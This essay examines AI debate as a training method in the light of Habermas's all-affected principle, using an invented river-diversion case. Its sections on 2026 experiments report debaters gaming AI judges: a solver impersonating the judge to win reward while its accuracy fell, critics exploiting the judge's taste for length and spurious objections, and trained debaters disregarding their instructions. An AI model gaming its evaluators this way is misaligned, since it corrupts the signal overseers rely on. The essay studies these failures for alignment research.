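# The all-affected principle and the single human judge in AI debate on moral questions

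## What are AI debate and the all-affected principle?

AI debate is a method for training AI systems. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the verdict determines the reward used to train the systems. The all-affected principle, from political and moral philosophy, holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle has little bearing on debates about factual questions, such as whether a proof contains a mistake. But when the question is what people ought to do, a single judge rules on a matter in which many others have a stake. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in open argument.

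### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI, as a way to supervise machines on tasks that are hard for people to judge. A person can teach a machine a simple task by demonstrating it. For a harder task, the person may be unable to demonstrate anything but can still recognise success. For example, nobody can show an oddly built robot how to do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. For still harder tasks, a person cannot assess the result unaided because the flaw in an answer is too subtle to spot. A second machine could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be flawed too, so the first machine needs a chance to reply, and continuing this exchange leads to a debate.

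The game has five steps:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each system states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which system won.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge this instruction: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Because human time is expensive, a model that predicts human verdicts can judge most of the training debates. Unlike a barrister, who has to argue the client's side, each debater chooses what to defend, so neither is forced to lie. The hope is that training teaches them that honesty wins. After training, the system can simply give the answer it would have opened with, without debating it.

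That hope rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a lying system faces an opponent with a strong incentive to expose it, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat this as an empirical claim that might hold for some kinds of question and fail for others.

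Their running example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one system resigns because it has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. Neither system lists every consideration. The debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, but that path is evidence about the rest of the tree because strong opponents chose each step, and the losing side would have raised a better objection if one existed.

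Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that returns yes or no. Alone, H can answer only easy questions, and its answer to a question q is written H(q). If a system supplies evidence x for H to check, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) returns yes?" If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) returns yes?" Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" condition. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

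So in theory, a debate can lead a judge to an answer they could never have found alone. But H stays fixed throughout, and the winning answer is the one that H accepts at the end of the best line of argument. A human judge may change their mind many times during the debate, but always by their own standard, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that this standard is right.

In the 2018 paper's one small experiment, two programs committed to rival readings of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that could see nothing else. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. Researchers have since studied debates in natural language. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed people AI debates about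 little-known scientific and technological developments, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% after. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no such gain. With weaker AI models as judges, the results were mixed. Researchers have also used debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that adding a critic's turn made a model less prone to exploit weaknesses in an AI judge's scoring.

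There is some evidence against the central claim. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates over detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic, such as empty jargon or a disguised fallacy. The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues had kept only tactics that swayed at least one of six AI judges beforehand, so the figure measures the effect of selected tactics and not how often debaters would find them by chance, though training also selects for whatever wins.

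Carro and Liu could both check verdicts against known answers, but moral questions have no agreed answers. Irving and colleagues had already acknowledged that a reader might trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They also wondered whether argument can move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) argues that anyone who wants to train systems by debate should also test it on subjective and moral questions.

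### Habermas's two principles

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist who took a prominent part in his country's public debates for some seven decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, learning of Nazi atrocities from the Nuremberg trials as a teenager shaped his political outlook for life. He developed his theory of morality, discourse ethics, in essays from 1983 onwards. It centres on two principles, which he reworded more than once.

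Under the 1992 version of the discourse principle, (D), the only valid norms are those to which "all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourse". A norm is a general rule of conduct, not a ruling on one case. Rational discourse is argument in which anyone able to speak and act may take part, anyone may question any assertion, and no one may silence others by coercion.

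The universalization principle, (U), states what they would be agreeing to. In its 1996 wording, a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values. "General observance" means that people have to consider what happens when everybody follows the rule, which may differ a good deal from what happens when one person follows it once. They also have to consider the effects on each person separately, so a rule that makes a population better off in total still fails if some members could not accept what it does to them. Philosophers dispute whether Habermas ever justified (U), but it is clear enough to apply.

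Habermas designed both principles to oppose the idea that one conscientious person could test a norm alone. Under Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, each person considers whether they could will their own rule of action as a universal law. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) objects that Kant assumed a person could imagine themselves in everyone else's situation. He thought this assumption fails where people live very differently and understand themselves differently, so everyone also has to test the norm from their own point of view.

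Late in life, Habermas made a similar complaint about AI. Researchers affiliated with Google DeepMind had built a tool to mediate group deliberation and named it the "Habermas Machine" without his approval. *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), citing a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, says that he publicly distanced himself from the tool in April 2025 and argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. The company replied that it did not intend to use his name in future. Renn's obituary for the Max Planck Society, *Jürgen Habermas* (2026), describes his objection as the view that human understanding cannot be delegated to a machine. Habermas died on 14 March 2026, aged 96.

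### From the traveller to the river

AI debate and these principles can conflict, as an invented example shows. During a drought, a water authority is considering whether to divert a third of a river to a city. The decision affects 100,000 city residents, 2,000 farmers, 300 fishers who live across a border, people not yet born, and the river's animals. Two AI systems debate whether the authority may divert the water, one arguing for and one against, before a judge who lives in the city.

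Strictly speaking, (D) and (U) apply to norms, and the authority faces a single case. A yes would rest on a norm something like "in a drought, a city may take a third of a river even if others lose by it." Applying (U) means considering a world in which every city acts on that norm, including any city upstream of the judge's own.

In the vacation debate, the judge is also the traveller, and so the main person affected. Other people have some stake, perhaps a companion or an employer, but if the best available arguments persuade the traveller to accept Bali, then the person who has to live with the choice has accepted it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, retell the example with the reader as both judge and traveller. They say they deal mainly with one individual's values because the problem is hard enough for one person, not because groups are unimportant.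 Habermas would class the vacation question as pragmatic, or at most as ethical, his word for questions about what is a good life for me or for us. He would not call it moral, because moral questions, for him, concern what is equally in the interest of all.

The city judge is affected too, but as one of 102,300 living people and on the side that gains the water. The traveller's choice of Bali is evidence that Bali suits the traveller, whereas the city judge's approval of the diversion would be evidence of what one city resident found convincing. Whether a farmer or a fisher could accept the same arguments would remain unknown, because under the rules of the game nobody asks them.

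Debates are short because the debaters skip arguments that would not move the judge. This is useful when a traveller is choosing a vacation, but it is also awkward in the river case, where the skipped arguments might include the fishers' losses. The system arguing against the diversion can mention the fishers, and will if a city resident seems likely to care about them. Irving and colleagues raise the related worry that a debate follows one line of evidence, while many judgments require weighing several together. They think debate can handle considerations that combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but they are unsure about the rest, and it is not obvious that a city's need for water and a farmer's livelihood can be added together.

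### A right to take part, or a test of validity

Democratic theorists also use the phrase "all affected" to describe the view that people have a right to take part in making decisions that affect them. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes the principle's appeal to the basic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. In a later version of the text, Warren traces the principle to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all".

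Warren lists Habermas among the sources of this democratic principle, and the name "all-affected principle" is often used for (D) and (U) as well, because all three hold that everyone affected must count. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, points out that (D) is a hypothetical test. A norm passes if all those affected could accept it in rational discourse, even if nobody ever consults them. The democratic principle requires actual participation, so it can cover only those able to participate, and Lagerspetz's own formulation limits the right to competent adults. (D) therefore covers people not yet born, while the democratic principle does not. It makes sense to ask whether a future person could accept a rule about rivers, even though no future person can vote on one. The river's animals don't fit easily under either principle, because they can neither vote nor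 agree.

Even among living people, a decision can satisfy one claim without the other. Suppose the authority gives all 102,300 people, including the fishers, an equal vote on the diversion. This satisfies the democratic principle, because everyone able to take part has done so. But city residents hold almost 98% of the votes. If they vote to supply their own taps, the diversion passes even if it ruins the farmers, who could hardly accept the rule behind it. Conversely, an official working alone might draft a rule for droughts, with compensation and limits, that every affected person could accept, even though nobody had voted on it.

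Lagerspetz concludes that (D) has no necessary connection to the democratic principle. That is right about the wording of (D), but the two were closer for Habermas than this conclusion suggests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, (U) reconstructs an actual practice in which people find out whether a norm is valid by arguing about it with one another. Participation is therefore how people find out what everyone could accept, whether or not it is also a right.

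A lone judge in the city clearly fails the democratic test unless the authority gives the other 102,299 people, who have no part in the verdict, a say in some other way. It is less clear whether the judge fails the moral test, which depends on what the farmers and fishers could accept. A careful judge, with the help of two strong debaters, might conceivably work that out without ever having met a farmer or fisher.

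## What does it take for a norm to be acceptable to everyone affected?

The city judge would have to work out different things depending on the exact wording of (D) and (U), which Habermas kept changing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of his books contains a settled statement of discourse ethics. He developed it in essays over two phases, roughly 1983 to 1990 and 1991 to 1996, and some of the changes between the phases affect the river case.

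### The early and late versions

Under the 1983 version of (D), a norm can claim validity only if everyone approves of it, or could approve of it, as a participant in a practical discourse, which is a rational discourse about what ought to be done. Under the 1983 version of (U), a norm is valid only if everyone affected can accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance is likely to have for everyone's interests, and prefers them to those of the known alternatives.

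In 1992 Habermas widened (D) from a principle of morality to one covering all norms of action, including laws. The new version commits anyone who accepts it to less, because it leaves open what kind of argument has to persuade the participants. People might agree to a parking rule because it works, but a ban on torture has to win agreement on moral grounds.

Habermas strengthened (U) in 1996. Under the 1983 wording, a norm that failed the test was invalid, but a norm that passed might still be invalid for some other reason. Under the 1996 wording, a norm is valid "if and only if" it passes, so passing is enough. (The published English translation has the looser "is valid when", which the Stanford Encyclopedia amends.) The later version also adds people's values to their interests and drops the comparison with known alternatives. The people along the river would no longer have to compare the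 diversion with rationing or a desalination plant, though anyone who would prefer rationing still has a reason to refuse.

(U) tests norms but doesn't generate them. Candidate norms come from people's actual conflicts, and in AI debate the systems' opening answers could supply them. Habermas compared the role of (U) to that of induction in science. It takes people from the effects on each of them to a norm for all of them, much as induction takes a scientist from single observations to a general law.

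Validity also differs from truth. Habermas holds that agreement among informed people is only a sign that a factual claim is true, but that it helps to make a norm valid. So whether a proof contains a mistake doesn't depend on what a judge decides, while the only standard for a verdict on the diversion norm is what the people affected could agree on.

### Applying (U) to the river

People applying (U) to the norm behind the diversion start with the foreseeable consequences and side effects. If the remaining water grows too warm for the fish and nobody could have predicted this, the people who accepted the norm made no error of reasoning, but they have to examine it again once they find out. Identifying consequences is the most factual part of the test, and probably where two strong debaters could help a judge most.

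When everyone follows a norm, it has effects that a single emergency would never produce. Farmers who know they may lose a third of the river's water in any drought may stop planting orchards, which take years to pay off. Cities that can count on the farmers' water may stop repairing leaking pipes.

The next element is the interests and values of each individual. The fishers have an interest in their income, and they may also value a way of life that their families have followed for generations. Compensation could replace the income, but the way of life could still die out. The 1983 wording mentioned only interests. Habermas explains that he added values to stop people from pushing aside the worldviews of particular individuals or groups.

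Everyone must also accept these effects freely, which rules out threats and bargains. Habermas distinguishes an agreement, which people reach because the reasons convince them, from a contract, which each party enters for its own advantage. If the fishers take the city's money because they expect to lose the water anyway, they have made a contract but have not accepted the norm. They accept it if they come to think that a norm with compensation written into it treats them fairly.

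Finally, they must accept the effects jointly. Each person has to look at the norm from everyone else's position as well as their own. Habermas thinks this takes more than sympathy, because people may have to change how they describe themselves and one another. City residents who call the water that reaches the sea "wasted" may have to give up the word once they learn that the fishers depend on that water for their living. Philosophers disagree about whether one person could do this alone.

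The diversion norm as it stands would almost certainly fail, because it puts no limit on what others may lose. A better candidate might be "in a drought, drinking water comes first, provided that the city rations its own use and compensates those who lose." Whether that norm passes depends on what "everyone's interests" means in (U).

### The same interest or overlapping interests?

Finlayson points out in *Does Hegel's Critique of Kant's Moral Theory Apply to Discourse Ethics?* that the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that everyone must have the same interest in the norm, and therefore the same reason to accept it, or that everyone must have some interest in it, though perhaps a different one for each person.

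Finlayson imagines a farming co-operative of atheist vegetarians and religious meat-eaters. They all agree that eating pork is wrong, but neither group finds the other's reason convincing. If a norm can be valid when people accept it because of different interests, the ban on pork is valid. But their agreement is a coincidence, and Habermas wanted (U) to separate reasoned agreement from such coincidences.

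Finlayson concludes that Habermas must have meant the same interest, since Habermas repeatedly equates interests that can be made general with interests that everyone has in common. On this reading, very few norms pass. Everyone shares an interest in clean air, but a parent can have an interest in caring for their own children that nobody else shares. The reading also makes agreement about norms harder to reach than agreement about facts, which people can reach for different reasons. If one person hears a clock strike noon and another looks at a watch, they can agree on the time because each can see that the other has a good reason.

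The clock suggests a reading between the two, on which a norm would pass if each person could recognise everyone else's reasons as good ones without having the same reasons. The pork ban would fail. The amended drought norm might pass, because fishers can see that the city residents' thirst is a good reason, and city residents can see that the fishers' loss of livelihood is one too. Finlayson thinks (U) needs to be weakened in some such way but warns that this would force changes elsewhere in the theory. Habermas seems to lean towards this reading in his comments on the 1996 wording. He lets people bring their different interests and values into the argument, and he expects the reasons they give to lose their tie to the person who gave them.

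### The rules of discourse

Habermas hoped to show that anyone who argues seriously is already committed to (U). He began with the rules of argument itself. Some are rules of logic, such as not contradicting oneself. Others concern honesty: speakers should assert only what they believe, and should give reasons when someone asks for them. The rest protect the discussion from coercion and inequality, and for these he borrowed a list from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

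1. Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

The list is a sample, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Habermas never gave a complete one. He identified such rules by looking for performative contradictions, in which the act of saying something conflicts with what the speaker says. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." Saying "we convinced the farmers by keeping them out of the room" would be a similar contradiction, because keeping people out of a discussion isn't what convincing them means.

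Real discussions only approximate these rules, because people run out of time and patience, and some never hear about the discussion. Finlayson describes the rules as ideals that people must assume they are following whenever they think they are arguing and not merely manipulating one another.

AI debate partly meets the rules. Each system can question anything the other asserts, but the farmers and fishers can't question anything or say what they need, and the debaters have no duty to mean what they say. Habermas also calls argument a "cooperative competition", in which people compete to give the better argument but all want to reach agreement. The debaters don't share that aim, since one wins only if the other loses.

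### From the rules to (U)

The derivation has two premises. One is the rules of discourse, and the other is what Habermas called a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm. Habermas gives only an informal version of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody with a relevant contribution may be excluded, and everyone has an equal chance to speak. So only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can influence the outcome.
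2. Nobody may deceive or coerce anyone. So nothing except reasons can tip the balance.
3. Each participant assumes that the others are also seeking agreement. So if they accept a norm, they accept it together.
4. To justify a norm is to win this kind of agreement among all those it concerns. So a justified norm is one whose effects on each person everyone could freely and jointly accept, which is what (U) requires.

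According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Habermas's critics accept this as a logical derivation, and none of his followers do either, except possibly the philosopher William Rehg.

The problem seems to start in step 1, because giving everyone an equal right to speak is not the same as giving everyone's interests equal weight. Suppose a utilitarian, who judges norms by their effect on total welfare, joins the discussion about the river, listens to everyone, says only what they believe and threatens nobody. They argue that the diversion norm is valid because the city gains more than the fishers lose, whether or not the fishers could ever accept it. The utilitarian has broken none of the rules. Habermas could reply that they have misunderstood what it means to justify a norm to the people who must live under it. But then the idea of justification is no longer weak, and it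 already contains most of (U).

Other critics said the argument was circular because its rules already contained moral assumptions. Habermas answered that the rules impose duties of argument, not moral duties. People can be obliged to hear the fishers out without being obliged to leave them any water. This is a fair answer, but it makes the derivation harder to complete, because rules with less moral content can establish less about how people should treat one another after the discussion ends.

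### Repairs

Rehg tried to supply the missing steps. Finlayson says this attempt revealed some of the difficulties, and argues that the premise about justification rests on assumptions about the moral importance of interests and needs that not every culture shares.

Habermas gradually retreated from his 1983 argument, in which he argued for (U) first and inferred (D) from it. In the 1990s he reversed the order, and he kept adding stronger premises. He also began to present (U) as an abductive proposal, meaning a hypothesis that someone adopts because it would make good sense of the facts. Here the facts are the situation of a community whose shared religious or moral outlook has broken down. Its members still argue about right and wrong, and they don't want to settle their disputes by force or mere compromise. They fail to find a common idea of the good life. All they still share is the practice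 of arguing, and (U) is a proposal for how that practice could settle moral disputes. The proposal gains support if it picks out norms that everyone could endorse, such as human rights, and doesn't lead to absurd results.

In later work, Finlayson defended this approach and called (U) an inference to the best explanation. Konrad Ott instead treated (D) and (U) together as principles that people imply when they argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that both accounts needed support from Habermas's theory of modernisation, which describes how societies move from traditional authority to reasons that anyone can challenge. Treating (U) as a hypothesis is more modest than deriving it and, to that extent, more believable. But it still has to be better than rival hypotheses, including the utilitarian's.

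Seyla Benhabib proposed a simpler repair that keeps (D) and drops (U) as redundant. She would support (D) with two openly moral premises, universal respect and "egalitarian reciprocity", which is roughly the idea that everyone has the same standing in the discussion. This gives up on convincing a moral sceptic, who can reject the premises. It would change little in the river case, where a norm would still need the possible agreement of the farmers and fishers, but nobody would have to settle what counts as everyone's interest.

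### The charge of Eurocentrism

Amy Allen objects to the part of the theory that several of these repairs rely on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she argues that Habermas's case for (D) and (U) depends on treating modernisation as a learning process, and therefore on a view of history in which European modernity is an advance over other ways of life. On that view, a society that settles disputes over water by deferring to elders or sacred tradition has yet to learn something that modern European societies have learned.

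Habermas conceded that European assumptions might have slipped into (U) when he proposed it as a hypothesis, and he offered the derivation to dispel the suspicion. He reasoned that people in all cultures argue, so a principle drawn from the rules of argument would belong to no culture in particular. But few philosophers accept the derivation, and later in the same essay Habermas says that it needs support from modernisation theory. His defence therefore still relies on the assumption that Allen attacks. Benhabib's version may be less open to this objection, because it starts from respect for persons and may not need a theory of history, although a critic could still ask whose idea of respect it uses.

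Allen objects to Habermas's reasons for (U), which leaves open whether people elsewhere could reach a similar principle from other reasons. But the objection makes it harder to assume that the fishers across the border would recognise (U) as a neutral test.

### Which questions fall under (U)?

Even if (U) is sound, it covers only some of the questions that people might put to a debate. In the 1990s Habermas distinguished ethical questions, which concern the good life, from moral ones. Only people who share certain values can settle an ethical question together, and no ethical value can outweigh a valid moral norm. A city may decide to be a place of gardens and fountains, but that ideal can't justify taking water that others are morally entitled to.

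Many philosophers doubt that the right and the good can be sharply separated. Benhabib, Hilary Putnam and others argue that ideas of the good are present throughout Habermas's own account of a valid norm, and Habermas admitted that a remnant of the good is still at the core of the right. Charles Taylor and Martin Seel put the good before the right. Rainer Forst is one of the few who defend the distinction.

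The 1996 wording of (U) shows why ethical and moral questions are hard to separate. The fishers' attachment to their way of life and the city's wish for gardens are both ethical matters, yet they also count as "value-orientations" that others have to consider. The diversion is a moral question because it affects people who don't share the city's values, so nobody can classify a question from its wording alone. "What kind of city do we want to be?" sounds ethical, but it becomes a moral question if the answer involves diverting the fishers' water. In a debate, the system arguing for the city would have an incentive to frame the question as ethical.

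The other limit is that (U) tests general norms and does not decide single cases. In *The Sense of Appropriateness*, the legal theorist Klaus Günther calls it a misunderstanding to think that justifying a principle automatically leads to its right application. Nobody can foresee every situation in which a norm might apply. *Klaus Günther e a nova perspectiva sobre a teoria da argumentação* (Bresolin, 2016) explains that people need a separate discourse of application, in which they consider the particular situation and find the norm that fits it best. Habermas adopted the idea, and his second volume of essays on discourse ethics is titled *Justification and Application* in English.

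Suppose everyone along the river could accept both that drinking water comes first in an emergency and that nobody may destroy another group's livelihood. These norms rarely conflict, but they do in a severe drought, even though both remain valid. People then have to ask how much of the diverted water is for drinking and how much for swimming pools, whether the fishers could work elsewhere for a season, and whether the river would recover. The answers show which norm fits this drought, and they might be different in the next one.

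| Question put to the debate | Kind of question | Does (U) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this proof contain a mistake? | Factual | No |
| Where should I go on vacation? | Pragmatic, or at most ethical | No |
| Should our city keep its old festival? | Ethical, if outsiders are unaffected | No |
| May cities take water that others depend on? | Moral norm | Yes |
| What should the law on water rights be? | Legal norm | (D) applies, and the law must not violate valid moral norms |
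| May this authority divert a third of this river? | Single case with a moral side | Only to the norms involved; the ruling also needs a discourse of application |

The water authority's question is in the last row. A judge could approve the diversion even if no one had stated the norm behind it, and could be persuaded by a reason that would fail as a general rule, such as the size of the city. To apply (U), the authority could hold two debates, one on which norms should govern droughts and another on which of those norms fits this drought.

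## What does a system learn when one person's verdict is the training signal?

Suppose the developers of an AI system train it on the debate about which norms should govern droughts. One debater opens with norm A, which lets a city divert a third of a river during a drought. The other opens with norm B, which lets a city divert a tenth and requires it to compensate those who lose out. The judge, who lives in the city, reads the exchange and picks A.

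### From a verdict to a changed model

The training software turns the verdict into a reward, say 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what text it produces, so that the winner's statements become slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less. The two debaters are usually copies of one model, so this verdict makes that model more likely to propose A and to use the arguments that beat B. After many thousands of verdicts, the model tends to produce whatever wins.

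The model receives only the reward from the judge. The judge may have spent an hour weighing the fishers' losses against the city's need for water, or may have skipped that part of the transcript, but the reward is 1 either way. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that the judge's verdicts are the debaters' only incentive in training to be truthful. The debaters likewise have no incentive to be fair to the fishers unless judges reward it.

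Irving and colleagues propose that most verdicts come from a judge model, which learns to predict human verdicts from the small share of debates that people judge themselves. If judging is easier than debating, as the method assumes, the judge model can be less capable than the debaters and needs less data. Developers can test it by comparing its verdicts with a person's on the same debates.

A judge model can score well on that test and still get a whole class of debates wrong. Suppose people judge 2,000 debates, the judge model decides another 200,000, and it matches human verdicts 95% of the time. If harm to a small group decides only one debate in fifty, the judge model could get every one of those debates wrong and still score 95%. The debaters would have many chances to exploit the mistake, because they train mostly against the judge model. If everyone who judged the first 2,000 debates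 lived in the city, even a flawless judge model would only predict what city residents think.

### Who judges in 2026

In both 2026 training experiments that Carro and colleagues cite, the judge was an AI model. This continues earlier work. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that debate training raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the training used no answer key.

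The Google DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used competition mathematics. One copy of a model wrote a solution, another copy wrote a short critique, and a weaker model judged whether the solution's final answer was right. The judge followed written instructions, and training did not change it. The researchers ran it eight times on each debate and rewarded each side with its share of the votes, so if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging eight runs reduces the judge's random variation but does not correct mistakes it makes every time.

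Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers contained text impersonating another participant, such as the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The critic's main benefit was to prevent this collapse, and accuracy held after peaking. The critic also raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

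The researchers also found that the reward overrode the instructions. They told some critics to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and told others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both groups were equally adversarial and picked at trivial points. The effect was sometimes benign. A solver told to give wrong answers gradually learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, since correct solutions won more often. Similarly, a developer who merely instructs debaters to give the fishers' interests equal weight should expect them to stop doing so if city judges don't reward it.

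A further experiment, which used only a fifth of the training problems, suggested that skill at persuading the judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics does. The researchers think this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If they are right, and if the same is true of moral leanings, a debater who discovers that a judge cares little about people across a border could use this in debates about hospitals and factories as well as rivers.

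The critics exploited the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer until it won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment in which the solutions improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

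A critic doesn't help every judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker AI judge on programming and logic problems, without training any of them. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings. There, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Developers could measure both conditions on problems like these before training. On the drought norms, they could measure only whether the judge checks the critic's claims, because nobody has a list of right answers to test the critic and the judge against.

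The same lack of an answer key would make exploitation hard to detect. The Google DeepMind researchers knew their solver was fooling the judge because they could see its accuracy fall as its reward rose. In training on moral questions, they would see only the rising reward. For tasks without clear answers, they propose that a more powerful AI judge's verdicts could replace the known answers. That would reveal crude tricks such as impersonation. But if the two judges disagreed about how much the fishers matter, the comparison would not show which judge was right.

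In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team expects people to write the rules of debate and audit the results, not to judge individual outputs. As in the original proposal, the trained system answers without a debate. This is sensible for a mathematics problem, since a correct solution is no worse when it is given without the failed objections to it.

It matters more when the water authority asks such a system which norm should govern droughts. The system answers with norm A, and perhaps gives reasons. The debates that shaped the answer took place during training, probably about other subjects, in front of an AI judge. A fisher who reads the answer cannot find out whether anyone raised the loss of the fishing grounds, or what the reply was, and cannot add an objection that both debaters missed. The authority could ask for a new debate and publish it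 so that the fishers could read the arguments, but their objections would still come too late to affect what the system had learned, unless the developers retrained it.

### The judge defines the answer

The PSPACE result can sound like a promise that debate finds the right answer to almost any question. What it actually promises depends on the judge, as a very small debate can show. The first debater argues that the city may divert a third of the river, and can open with the need for drinking water or with the needs of local businesses. The second debater can reply that the fishers will lose their living, or that the city wastes water through leaking pipes. The judge then rules. Here are the verdicts that two invented judges would give:

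| Opening | Reply | City judge | Fisher judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People need drinking water | The fishers lose their living | Yes | No |
| People need drinking water | The city's pipes leak | Yes | Yes |
| Businesses need water | The fishers lose their living | Yes | No |
| Businesses need water | The city's pipes leak | No | No |

In front of the city judge, the first debater can open with drinking water and win against either reply, so the answer under perfect play is yes. In front of the fisher judge, the second debater can beat either opening by pointing to the fishers' living, so the answer is no. The result reverses only because the judges disagree about how much a lost living counts. They accept the same facts and even agree about the pipes, and neither debater has lied or overlooked an argument.

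Longer debates have far more branches, but they depend on the judge in the same way. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a fast judge so that perfect play solves it. The judge is chosen to suit the problem. For Go, the right judge checks the rules and counts the score, and anyone who knows the rules can select that judge, even if they play badly. On a moral question, a developer starts with a judge and has no agreed rulebook for checking whether it is the right one. The mathematics still works, but the judge now determines which problem is being solved, because the debate counts as correct whatever answer the judge would accept after perfect play.

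*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) states this dependence formally. It treats the judge as a function of the question and the transcript, and notes that this function "completely determines" the function that the debate computes. Its main result is that the judge has to read very little. One debater writes out an entire calculation, the other points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with about a million steps, the judge needs to read just 23 bits, 20 to find the step and 3 to check it.

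Debate can save a judge time by narrowing a disagreement to a single disputed step. On a moral question, however, that step may be a value judgement, such as whether a town's need for water outweighs the end of a fishing community. Two strong debaters could resolve every factual dispute and leave the judge with exactly that question. The judge would then settle the debate despite having put very little effort into it.

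Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work on debate represents human judgement as a black-box oracle, which answers any question without showing how it reached the answer. They do the same, using one oracle that answers yes or no. This simplification does little harm when the question is whether a published paper supports a claim, since careful readers will mostly agree. But no single oracle represents human judgement on how much a fisher's living matters.

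Their debate protocol might still reduce the problem. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in them. For example, if a claim needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, an argument that 66 support it can survive many errors, but one error ruins an argument that only 50 do. An argument that survives errors would also survive some disagreement between judges. If a case for norm B rested on many considerations, a farmer and a city resident who differed on a few of them could still reach the same verdict. But everyone in the debate has to agree beforehand on how the smaller claims combine. In the drought debate, how to combine them is a large part of the dispute, and the fishers may believe that no number of other considerations can outweigh the loss of their living.

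Someone who believes in objective moral truths can fairly object that the city judge may simply be wrong, and that debate needs better judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes a standard that could define a better judge, namely the answer people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and no biases, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But Irving and Askell expect disagreements between individuals and cultures to persist even under those conditions. In such cases, they want an AI system to recognise the disagreement and either take an action that is reasonable on every view or leave the question to further human deliberation. The system can only do this if it learns that people disagree, and ordinary training may hide that disagreement.

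### Many people, each judging alone

The phrase "single judge" needs some care. A developer who trains on human judgements normally hires many people, so no one person's values shape the whole model. But each of them usually judges alone, and training then combines their verdicts. (Several judges can also rule together on the same debate, which raises different issues.)

A judge model trained on such verdicts is given the transcript and the result, but not who the judge was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied the standard way of training models on human preferences, in which people compare two responses and a model learns a score that predicts their choices. They proved that when hidden context affects the choices, the learned scores rank responses by a voting rule called the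 Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to each of the alternatives.

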